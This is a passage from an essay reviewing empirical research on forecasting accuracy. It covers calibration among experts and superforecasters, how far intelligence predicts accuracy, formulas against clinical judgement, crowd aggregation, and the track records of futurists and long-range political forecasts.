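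The way the economists revised their forecasts is more damaging. They lowered them in small steps, so one cut tended to follow another, and in April of the recession year they still expected growth in 69 of the 153 cases. A forecaster who used new information fully would make the whole change at once, and nobody could predict the direction of the next revision. Some of the gradual change may come from averaging the forecasts of economists who change their minds at different times. But it seems that economists could have reduced part of the error by using information they already had.

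Senior finance executives give ranges that are too narrow when they forecast stock market returns. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed such executives at American companies every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. They asked for a low and a high estimate of the coming year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The return was supposed to have a 10% chance of falling below the low estimate and a 10% chance of exceeding the high one, so it should have landed between them 80% of the time. It did so in 36.3% of 13,346 forecasts, and in only 59% even in the calmest quarters.

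The 13,346 forecasts are less informative than their number suggests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return. They cover only about ten years of the stock market, including the crash of 2008, and usually only 5 to 8% of those invited replied. The width of the intervals is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the market did next. The average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past yearly returns covered 42.2 points. The executives could have corrected most of this error by looking up the market's history, without any skill at predicting it. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020), Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues found that finance chiefs widened their intervals after a miss, but not by enough.

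A recent study found overconfidence among national security officials too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability judgements by nearly 2,000 officials from over 40 NATO members and partner countries. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 60% of the time (Dartmouth, *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, 2025). Some of the statements were about the present rather than the future, so the study partly tested general knowledge. Two minutes of training improved the officials' performance significantly, which suggests that much of the problem was habit rather than lack of ability.

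Experts also misjudge their own projects. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, the leaders of medical trials gave an average chance of 72% that their trial would close on time, but only 13% of the trials did. Their Brier score on this question was 0.52, when they could have scored 0.25 by always saying 50%, or 0.14 by using the base rate. They were better at judging whether the treatment would pass its main test. Given one trial that succeeded and one that failed, they would have rated the successful one higher about 77% of the time. But they were so overoptimistic that their Brier score was 0.25, the same as always saying 50%.

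The largest test of social scientists was a pair of tournaments, led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, on changes in American society during the Covid-19 pandemic. Teams of researchers received more than three years of monthly data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023, *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*). In the first tournament, 86 teams made predictions for the next 12 months. In the second, 120 teams made predictions six months later with newer data. The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with three simple methods: the historical average, a random walk (which adds typical past changes to the latest value) and a straight-line trend. They also compared forecasts from the first tournament with those of 802 members of the public.

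The scientists beat all three simple methods on only one of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. They did better than the public on four measures, with no clear difference on the other eight. Only one of the top teams from the first tournament also won in the second, so much of the difference between teams was probably luck. Beating all three methods was a demanding standard, because a team had to beat whichever one turned out best. Theories of polarisation also hadn't been developed with a pandemic in mind. Still, the public had the same data as the scientists, so the scientists' extra knowledge of their subjects was of little use on most measures. Expertise did help somewhat among the scientists, as teams that had studied the subject were more accurate. So were teams that used simple models and relied on past data.

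### Professionals who forecast well

Some professionals have much better records. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that Canadian government analysts had made in reports on the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The 15 analysts had attached a probability to each forecast, and outside experts later judged whether the events had happened. On 94% of the forecasts, the analysts were on the right side of 50%. The parts of their Brier score, in the order used earlier, were

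0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

The first number, f(1 − f), is the score they would have received by always forecasting the overall base rate. Their discrimination reduced it by 0.182, or 76%, and miscalibration added back very little. They were underconfident, unlike most other experts, who are overconfident. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, whereas experience made no difference among Tetlock's experts.

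Mandel and Barnes contrast their 76% with the 20% that Tetlock's best forecasters achieved, but the two groups answered different questions. The analysts also chose what to forecast. In one published example, they judged it very unlikely that two countries would start an offensive war within six months. In another, they were almost certain that distrust would keep a country and an armed group from forming a stronger alliance. Both forecasts predict little change. The base rate depends on wording, because changing "the president will stay in office" to "the president will fall" reverses the answer without making the outcome any harder to predict. A base rate near 40% or 60% therefore doesn't show that the outcomes were uncertain. Nobody tested how well a rule of "no change" would have done on these 1,514 statements. Without that comparison, the high score shows that the reports were reliable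 but not how much the analysts' expertise contributed.

Mandel and Barnes attribute the analysts' good results partly to accountability. Tetlock's experts were anonymous, while the analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers, and colleagues often commented on drafts. Accountability could well explain the analysts' caution. But Friedman's officials also had strong professional reasons to judge uncertainty well, and they were badly overconfident. They did, however, have less reason to take care over a survey than over a report.

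Feedback helps to explain why weather forecasters and professional bridge players are among the best-calibrated groups that researchers have studied. Both find out quickly and repeatedly whether they were right. But feedback can't explain the Canadian analysts' record, because they received none systematically. Finance chiefs get clear feedback every year but learn too little from it.

Forecasting is easier over a short horizon. Economists who miss a recession a year ahead usually see it by autumn of the recession year. The Canadian analysts looked ahead about a year at most, but they were just as accurate on events due after six months as on events due sooner. The type of question is the most likely explanation for most of the gap between them and Tetlock's experts, though nobody can be sure until both kinds of expert answer the same questions.

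Expertise can also help when a forecast closely resembles a problem the expert has worked on before. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science*, researchers who predicted the effects in a behavioural experiment had a median squared error of 0.09, against 0.28 for participants recruited at a university. But in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers with expertise in the topic did slightly worse than other cancer researchers at predicting whether five published experiments would replicate, with a Brier score of 0.44 against 0.38 (the average for all of them was 0.40). None of the five experiments replicated, so any group that was more optimistic about the field would have scored worse.

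### Formulas against expert judgement

Simple rules had also beaten experts in research before Tetlock's. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl, in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reviewed about 20 comparisons between professionals and formulas on tasks such as predicting students' grades or whether parolees would reoffend. The professionals could weigh the evidence however they liked, while the formulas combined a few recorded facts in a fixed way. In almost every comparison, the formula did as well as the professionals or better.

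Later reviews confirmed the result on a larger scale. William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47% of the studies and experts in 6 to 16%, with the rest close to a tie. In 2013 Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found a larger gap in hiring. Ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with later job performance when experts combined the information about candidates in their heads, and 0.44 when a formula combined it.

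Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. Suppose that an expert roughly follows a sensible rule but applies it unevenly, giving the same file a higher rating on Monday than on Friday. If these variations have nothing to do with the outcome, then

expert's accuracy = rule's accuracy × consistency,

where accuracy is the correlation with the outcome and consistency is the correlation between the expert's ratings and the expert's own rule. If the rule's accuracy is 0.5 and the expert's consistency is 0.8, the expert's accuracy is 0.4. The share of the variation accounted for is the square of the correlation, so it falls from 25% to 16%, and the expert loses more than a third of the rule's predictive power through unevenness alone.

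In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested this idea on 29 clinicians who had used a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses, and the formula was usually more accurate than the clinician. Each formula contained only knowledge the clinician already had, but applied it the same way every time. Averaging several experts' opinions also removes some of this inconsistency, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. In Tetlock's study, the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts.

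Experts are still needed to decide what goes into the formula. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that formulas often work well even when they weight every factor equally, provided that a person has picked the right factors and knows whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Experts can also account for things the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts whether a man will go to the cinema on a given night, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Experts lose this advantage when they overrule the formula too often. Anyone with a spreadsheet can apply a formula consistently. A more intelligent forecaster might be better at telling which exceptions are real, but would first have to match that consistency.

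## Whether more intelligent people forecast better

The studies of experts compared people by their qualifications and experience, so they don't show how much intelligence helps. Intelligence predicts job performance, and investors with higher test scores tend to earn better returns, so it would be surprising if intelligence didn't help with forecasting at all. According to the second premise of the argument for modest advantages, intelligence may help, but the benefit fades above a moderate level of intelligence. Testing this requires many forecasts from people who have also taken intelligence tests.

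### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament between five university teams. The teams gave probabilities for the same questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by 1 April 2012. Most events were between a month and a year ahead, and IARPA chose questions to which a reasonable answer was between 10% and 90% (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin every year. Its volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*).

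At the end of each year, the project put its superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, in elite teams for the following year. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) still recommend roughly this method to anyone with the resources: start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%.

Some people will reach the top 2% by luck, but Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters qualified again a year later. If only luck mattered, about 2% would have. Across all the forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next. The 70% figure probably overstates how stable individual talent is, because the superforecasters worked together in their second year, and good teammates improve forecasts.

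Mellers and colleagues found a lasting gap among the other volunteers too. The 100 best forecasters on the first 25 questions to close stayed ahead of the 100 worst for the whole two years, through the remaining 174 questions. Part of their lead may have come from training or teamwork, which the researchers had assigned at random, but forecasting accuracy is clearly more than luck.

### What goes with accuracy

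The 743 volunteers in the study had each made at least 30 forecasts. The researchers left the superforecasters out of the main analysis, but including them did not change the results. The table shows the correlations with accuracy, with the signs reversed so that a positive number means better forecasts.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating (number of forecasts per question) | 0.49 |
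| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Abstract pattern puzzles | 0.23 |
| All intelligence tests combined | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Problems with a tempting wrong answer | 0.15 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.22 means that intelligence accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy (0.22² = 0.048). Open-minded thinking accounts for 1%. The researchers measured it by asking people how much they agreed with statements about weighing evidence against their own beliefs. The volunteers also rated themselves as foxes or hedgehogs, but these ratings hardly predicted accuracy. That is surprising given Tetlock's earlier results, though a single question is a crude measure of how somebody thinks.

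Updating has the highest correlation partly because of how the tournament scored forecasts. A volunteer's score on a question was an average over all the days it was open, so people who came back after important news did better on the remaining days. When the researchers scored only first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared and the other associations stayed strong. The effect of updating therefore reflects effort and fresh information more than insight. In the researchers' statistical model, about a third of the link between intelligence and accuracy came from more intelligent people updating more often, perhaps simply because they enjoyed the task more.

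One result in the study directly supports the idea of a threshold. Scores on the pattern puzzles had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions, but only 0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues suggest that practice may level out differences in intelligence, at least among people who are all above average. That could well be right, but the last 50 questions may instead have been harder to predict by reasoning, or more affected by luck. Even if less intelligent forecasters do catch up after two years of practice and constant feedback, intelligence would still matter in a new field or wherever feedback is slow.

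Superforecasters are intelligent, but most are not geniuses. Tetlock and Gardner report in *Superforecasting* that the ordinary volunteers scored higher than about 70% of the population on tests of intelligence and knowledge, and the superforecasters higher than about 80%, which corresponds to an IQ of about 113. These figures look low compared with the results in the study by Mellers and colleagues. Their ordinary volunteers solved an average of 8.56 out of 12 pattern puzzles, while a sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto solved 7.07. On three problems with tempting wrong answers, the volunteers averaged 2.10 and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology averaged 2.18. Some volunteers may have seen those three problems before, since they are famous, but the typical volunteer was probably well above the 70th percentile.

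Tetlock says the strongest predictor of becoming a superforecaster is "perpetual beta", a commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself. He rates it as about three times as powerful a predictor as intelligence. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind this claim and for a definition of the term, but found neither.

### Test scores and track records

IARPA ran a second tournament in 2018 and 2019. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used it to compare two ways of finding good forecasters: testing them in advance and waiting to see how well they do. The first season had 326 active volunteers and 188 questions. The correlation between intelligence and accuracy was 0.20 to 0.22, depending on the accuracy measure, almost exactly the earlier result.

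In the second season they recruited 547 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked 398 questions. Only 11% of these forecasters had a bachelor's degree. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with scores on a number-sequence test and 0.23 to 0.28 with scores on a short numeracy test. Intelligence was therefore a useful predictor in both groups. Education was the most important background factor among the volunteers, accounting for 44% of what the tests and personal details could explain, against 21% for intelligence. But education explained nothing among the paid forecasters, perhaps because so few of them had degrees.

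Track records soon became more informative than test scores. After only 20 questions had resolved, people's past forecasts, including how many they had made, predicted their later accuracy better than all the tests did. For a stricter check, the researchers used the earlier questions to predict who would do well on a fresh set:

| Information about the forecaster | Volunteers | Paid forecasters |
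|---|---|---|
| Tests and personal details only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Track record only | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.39 | 0.54 |

The numbers are correlations between predicted and actual accuracy, with track records scored by the researchers' most elaborate method. Adding test scores to the track record did not improve the predictions.

A forecaster's track record predicts future accuracy better than intelligence does, which matters to someone hiring forecasters. But we can learn little from this about how much intelligence contributes, because the track record already reflects any effect intelligence had on past forecasts.

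A newer test, published in 2025, is designed to identify good forecasters in an hour. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that test scores explain 75% of the variation in people's accuracy. The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as well as established superforecasters, which suggests that this level of skill is less rare than the 2% cut-off implies. Sensitivity to base rates and skill at Bayesian reasoning both predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence.

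The 75% is less impressive than it sounds because the test includes real forecasting questions, so it partly uses forecasting to predict forecasting. The finding about specific abilities has two possible explanations. Good forecasting may depend on skills that people can learn whatever their intelligence. Alternatively, a test of Bayesian reasoning may improve predictions partly because it is another measure of intelligence. Short intelligence tests are inexact, so adding a second inexact test of the same ability gives better predictions than either test alone. Both explanations are probably partly true. An hour of training in probability improved forecasts without raising intelligence, which supports the first.

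### Predicting one's own lifespan

Tournament forecasters choose to enter, so they are unlike most people. Chris Dawson, an economist at the University of Bath, studied a more ordinary group in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025). The 3,946 participants came from a nationally representative survey of people over 50 in England. Between 2002 and 2019, interviewers repeatedly asked them to estimate their chance of living to a certain age, such as 75 or 85. Dawson compared the answers with official life tables and measured IQ with tests of memory, numeracy and verbal fluency.

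People with higher IQs made lifespan predictions that were closer to the life tables. ScienceBlog's *Higher IQ Predicts Better Life Decisions* gives a predicted error of 26.37 percentage points for people two standard deviations below the average IQ and 12.13 points for people two standard deviations above it. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*, reports that the less intelligent group's answers were further off in both directions, with no consistent lean towards optimism or pessimism, and varied more from one interview to the next. Inconsistency also made clinicians less accurate than formulas built from their own judgements.

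The two error figures imply that errors shrink by about 18% for each standard deviation of IQ, which matches Dawson's genetic estimate. When he used the test scores directly, the reduction was only about 10%. At that rate, the high-IQ group's errors would be about two thirds as large as the low-IQ group's, instead of less than half.

The genetic method, Mendelian randomisation, works because chance determines which half of each parent's genetic variants a child inherits. Dawson gave each person a score based on variants associated with higher IQ and found that people with higher scores made smaller errors. Wealth and schooling can't change the variants a person is born with, so it is hard to explain the result by saying that a comfortable life improves both test scores and judgement.

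This supports a causal role for intelligence, but only if the variants affect people's answers through intelligence alone, and they might also affect health or personality. Inheritance is also random only within a family, and parents who pass on helpful variants may provide a more helpful home. Dawson adjusted for parents' education and occupation, among other things, but accepts that the method cannot prove causation beyond all doubt. The genetic estimate could be larger because inexact test scores understate the effect, or because the variants do something besides raise IQ.

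The study also measured something narrower than forecasting in general. The University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025) confirms that people's estimates were compared with life tables, not with how long they actually lived. A seriously ill man who correctly expects to die soon would therefore have a large error, although Dawson adjusted for health and lifestyle. The task mostly tests whether people have a realistic idea of a base rate, which is useful in forecasting but which anyone can look up in a life table. The analysis also can't show whether the benefit of a higher IQ changes at some threshold, because Dawson modelled each extra standard deviation of IQ as reducing errors by the same percentage.

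### Clever volunteers and everyone else

The correlation between intelligence and forecasting accuracy is usually weaker among clever volunteers than in the whole population, an effect statisticians call range restriction. When everyone in a group has a similar IQ, differences in IQ can't explain much of the difference in their accuracy, even if intelligence matters a great deal.

Suppose that IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population but only 10 among the volunteers, and that its correlation with accuracy among the volunteers is 0.22. Let one unit of accuracy be the volunteers' standard deviation. Each IQ point then goes with 0.22/10 = 0.022 units of accuracy, and the variance that IQ leaves unexplained is 1 − 0.22² = 0.952. If both figures also hold in the population, a standard deviation of IQ there goes with 15 × 0.022 = 0.33 units. The total variance in accuracy is 0.33²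 + 0.952 = 1.061, so the correlation in the population is

0.33/√1.061 = 0.32.

In general, if r is the correlation in the sample and u is the population's standard deviation divided by the sample's, the corrected correlation is

R = ru/√(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

With a standard deviation of 7.5 among the volunteers, R would be 0.41. Nobody knows the right value of u for the Good Judgment Project, because its short tests don't convert neatly into IQ. As expected, Himmelstein and colleagues found that scores on the number-sequence test correlated less with accuracy among the volunteers (0.15 to 0.18) than among the less educated paid forecasters (0.30). But the paid forecasters also had to make at least five forecasts per session, so they differed less in effort, and this alone would make intelligence a better predictor.

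Random measurement error also reduces the correlation. The pattern puzzles had a reliability of 0.71, where 1 would mean no random error, and the accuracy scores 0.88. Correcting for both gives 0.23/√(0.71 × 0.88) = 0.29. With u at 1.5, as in the first example, the correlation rises to about 0.4, and intelligence would account for about a sixth of the variation in accuracy instead of a twentieth.

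The range correction assumes that an extra IQ point helps equally at every level, which the threshold premise denies. Some evidence supports the premise. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* notes that the one-hour test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, as we would expect if low ability hurts accuracy more than high ability helps it. But easy tests would produce the same pattern. In the Good Judgment Project, 86 to 93% of volunteers answered each of the three numeracy questions correctly, so those questions could not distinguish clever people from very clever ones. Scores on the pattern puzzles were further from the maximum, and they correlated with accuracy more strongly than scores on any other intelligence test.

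Intelligence predicted accuracy even among these volunteers, who were already well above average. If there is a threshold, it is therefore higher than "moderate" suggests. But the relationship fell to 0.10 by the end of the tournament, so practice may make intelligence less important.

### Beyond the human range

None of these studies can show how well something far more intelligent than any person would forecast. About one person in 740 has an IQ of 145 or more, so even a random sample of 743 people would contain about one. An IQ score also ranks a person against other people. About one person in 30,000 scores 160 or more, but there is no population in which to rank a score of 300, so it has no meaning.

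Extrapolating from the human data to greater intelligence would therefore be a guess. Even if accuracy rises steadily with intelligence among people, it might level off just above the human range, because no forecaster can do better than the predictability ceiling. Accuracy might also be flat among people but rise beyond them, because all human forecasters have similar limits on memory and reading speed. Nobody can read every relevant document before answering each of 200 questions, for example. If those limits account for much of the remaining error, we can learn little from comparing people about how well a forecaster without those limits would do.

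### What the correlation is worth

Correlations are easier to compare with the other gains in forecasting when converted into Brier points. The average participant in the study by Mellers and colleagues had a Brier score of about 0.15, and their statistics imply a standard deviation between forecasters of about 0.05. With a correlation of 0.22, forecasters one standard deviation higher in intelligence therefore score better by about 0.22 × 0.05 = 0.011 on average.

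If the trained and untrained groups are equal in size, the gap between their average scores is twice the correlation times the standard deviation, or 2 × 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.017. The same calculation gives a gap of 0.030 for working in a team. That is 20% of the average score, close to the 23% advantage for teams that Kokotajlo reports.

| Change | Approximate improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation more intelligence | 0.011 |
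| About an hour of training | 0.017 |
| Working in a team | 0.030 |
| Project's combined forecast instead of one average forecaster | 0.08 |

These are rough estimates, partly because the correlations adjust for the difficulty of the questions people chose and the standard deviation does not. Even so, a short course in probability seems to have improved forecasts more than an extra standard deviation of intelligence did. The evidence for training and teamwork is also better, because researchers assigned them at random, which is impossible with intelligence. Correcting for range restriction and inexact tests might raise the estimated effect of intelligence to about 0.02, which is still less than the effect of working in a team.

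The benefit of intelligence looks larger as a share of the reducible error. The project's combined forecasts scored about 0.07, so at least 0.08 of the average forecaster's 0.15 was reducible. An extra standard deviation of intelligence removes up to a seventh of the reducible error, or up to a quarter with the corrected figure.

Combining forecasts helps so much because of how squared errors behave. When a crowd gives its average probability as its forecast,

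crowd's score = average score of its members − variance of their forecasts.

Suppose one person gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 80%, and it happens. They score 0.16 and 0.04, an average of 0.10. Their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09, and the difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two forecasts. Because variance is never negative, a crowd's average forecast always scores at least as well as its members do on average, and the benefit grows with their disagreement.

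The Good Judgment Project improved on simple averaging by giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and then usually moving the result closer to 0 or 100%. If several people arrive at 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence justifies more than 70%. The project averaged the forecasts on a scale of odds and raised the result to a power estimated from past questions. For example, 70% is odds of about 2.33 to 1, and squaring them gives 5.44 to 1, or 84%. Mellers and colleagues report that the full method beat the simple average of an untrained control group by as much as 60%.

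### Small elite crowds

The tournament suggests that a large crowd of ordinary people cannot replace a few excellent forecasters, even if averaging the crowd's forecasts removes errors. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's summary that teams of ordinary forecasters beat the average of the crowd by about 10%, prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30%. Superforecasters were also more accurate looking 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were looking 100 days ahead.

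Averaging forecasts reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose that ordinary forecasters have a reducible error of 0.07, of which 0.02 comes from mistakes they all share. The average of n such people has a reducible error of 0.02 + 0.05/n, which stays above 0.02 however large the group is. If elite forecasters have a shared error of 0.01 and an individual error of 0.02, the average of ten has an error of 0.01 + 0.02/10 = 0.012.

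One question in the tournament was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Mellers and colleagues point out that people who had read that most members were in favour might think recognition was imminent, but people familiar with the UN would know how easily the permanent members of the Security Council could delay a vote. Adding people who had read the same headlines would not correct the mistake.

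The elite teams had advantages besides individual skill. Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that their members were more likely than other forecasters to share news and ask their teammates questions. The project also chose them for accuracy, not intelligence, so their success shows the value of forecasting skill, of which intelligence is only a part.

Himmelstein and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of intelligence itself. In averaging the crowd's forecasts, they gave more weight to people whose test results and personal details suggested they would forecast well. Among the volunteers, this improved the crowd's Brier score from 0.136 to 0.120, almost as much as the best method based on track records. Among the paid forecasters, it improved the score only from 0.170 to 0.166, while the best track-record method reached 0.162. The weights also reflected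 education, thinking style and knowledge, so intelligence accounts for only some of the gain.

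## The record of long-range and technology predictions

Most questions in the forecasting tournaments closed within about a year, so good results there don't show that able people can forecast decades ahead. Many able people have tried, including novelists, physicists, professional futurists and political scientists. Their old predictions are surprisingly hard to score, which makes it difficult to tell how much knowledge and intelligence help at that range.

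### Why the record is hard to score

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that he could learn little from them. One obstacle is vague wording. One forecast from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and whether that came true depends on what counts as reliable. A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would be 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check (it was about 370). But even precise forecasts can be hard to check. To score a 1980 prediction that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, scorers must decide where each city ends, and the sources they found had no figures for that exact year.

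Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so their scores depend on how confident we assume they were. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) discusses 100 technology forecasts from a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of them accurate. Muehlhauser interprets Kahn and Wiener as 90 to 95% confident. Their Brier score would be about 0.50 if they meant 95%, which is twice as bad as always saying 50%, but the same predictions would score 0.25 and be perfectly calibrated if they meant 45%.

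A hit rate of 45% is also hard to judge without a baseline. On yes-or-no questions, it is slightly worse than random guessing. But when a futurist predicts a particular machine in a particular decade, there are so many possibilities that a random guess would almost never be right. Anyone can also reach 100% by predicting only the obvious. The studies Muehlhauser found seldom compared the forecasts with those of a simple rule or a poll of educated people from the same time, either of which would show how hard the predictions were.

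People also tend to remember successful predictions, and few go back to count the failures. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil often repeat that 86% of his predictions came true. The software engineer Dan Luu checked the list behind one such claim and judged 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate, or 7%, to be correct. Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 successes to advertise.

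### Two verdicts on the futurists

Holden Karnofsky tried to avoid this bias in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. They had thought a lot about technology but were famous for their stories, so they weren't selected for having been right. Arb ignored their fiction and extracted every prediction it could find in 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction.

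The table covers predictions about 30 years or more ahead. Karnofsky leaves out the ambiguous cases and near misses when he calculates the share that came true. The last column counts them all as wrong, which is too harsh on the ambiguous ones.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right (Karnofsky) | Share right (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
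| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from what people expected at the time. Of the difficult predictions, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky thinks Asimov's record is impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and that the three together did about as well as one would expect of thoughtful people making a modest effort.

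Luu's verdict was much less favourable. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions as written, counting near misses as misses. Besides Kurzweil's 7%, he gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others had made predictions that were too vague or too far off to score. Luu also thinks that Arb was too generous. For example, Arb scored a series of questions from Asimov about what computers might do to professional sport as "unambiguously right".

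Assessments of Kurzweil's predictions depend heavily on the scoring method. Volunteers rated 105 of his predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Of all their votes, 12% were "true" and 52% "false". Karnofsky compares the votes on the true side of the scale with those on the false side and gets a ratio of almost one to three. Taking into account an earlier set of predictions that did better, he calls Kurzweil's record somewhere between mediocre and fine. Luu averages the votes for each prediction, and only 3 of the 105 (3%) come out as "true". He is right that adding up votes is a poor method when volunteers could skip any predictions they liked. But averaging pushes scores towards the middle of the scale, so fewer predictions come out as plainly false too (32, or 30%).

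Scorers disagree even when they use the same rubric. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model's scores matched Arb's on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had picked out, and the model generally scored more harshly. Ten predictions are far too few to measure the disagreement precisely, but it could easily change a hit rate by ten percentage points.

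Strict grading does not explain the whole gap. If every doubtful case counts as wrong, Asimov and Clarke still have hit rates several times those of the futurists, and Luu accepts that the novelists would stay well ahead under his own rules. The choice of whom to grade probably matters more. Writers become famous as futurists by describing startling futures, and startling predictions are usually wrong. In Tetlock's research, famous experts were less accurate than obscure ones, perhaps for the same reason.

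Accuracy also depends on the subject. In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti favourably assessed forecasts that various authors had made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Muehlhauser lists their study among those with many of the weaknesses described above, so it is hard to say how much skill the forecasts took. Armies work for decades towards goals they have announced, which may make their equipment easier to predict than consumer goods.

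### What the better predictors had in common

High ability was not enough to make these predictions accurate. Kaku, a professor of theoretical physics, interviewed more than 150 scientists for his book of predictions, yet he has the lowest score of anyone Luu rated on a reasonable number of predictions. Luu thinks the futurists failed because they applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth or quantum physics, to subjects they knew superficially. For example, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year within a decade. The actual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years per year, and it was not speeding up. Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would get cheaper but concluded that homes would have many of them, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly.

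For contrast, Luu looked at people he remembered as good predictors. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about the software industry in 2004, and Luu scores them at 50%. In internal memos from the 1990s, Microsoft's leaders foresaw that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. Luu credits them with deep knowledge of their field and a habit of examining their own mistakes. This contrast fits Tetlock's description of hedgehogs, who apply one theory everywhere, but it is weak evidence. Luu admits he chose these people because he already thought they had been right, and the memos are too vague about timing to score.

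Inside information may also explain much of their success. Luu recalls that computing trends that were obscure from outside seemed obvious after he joined Google in 2013. Even a clever outsider could not have seen the internal data. Yet Steve Ballmer, a later chief executive of Microsoft, had equally good information and said that the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share.

### Bombs and borders, 25 years on

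The best test of long-range political forecasting comes from a side project of Tetlock's study of experts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Unlike most long-range forecasts, these answered precise questions, gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and could all be checked by 2022.

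Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would publicly declare itself a nuclear power and confirm this with a test. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a region would break away from a country or a border would move. The researchers chose topics that change slowly because nobody could be expected to predict, for example, the American president 25 years ahead. They counted people as experts if the topic was a large part of their career, which in 1997 meant they had written about it. The non-experts were also highly educated.

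| | Nuclear, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | Borders, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that changed | 2% | 10% | 12% | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Brier score, always stating that share | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Brier score, non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Brier score, experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

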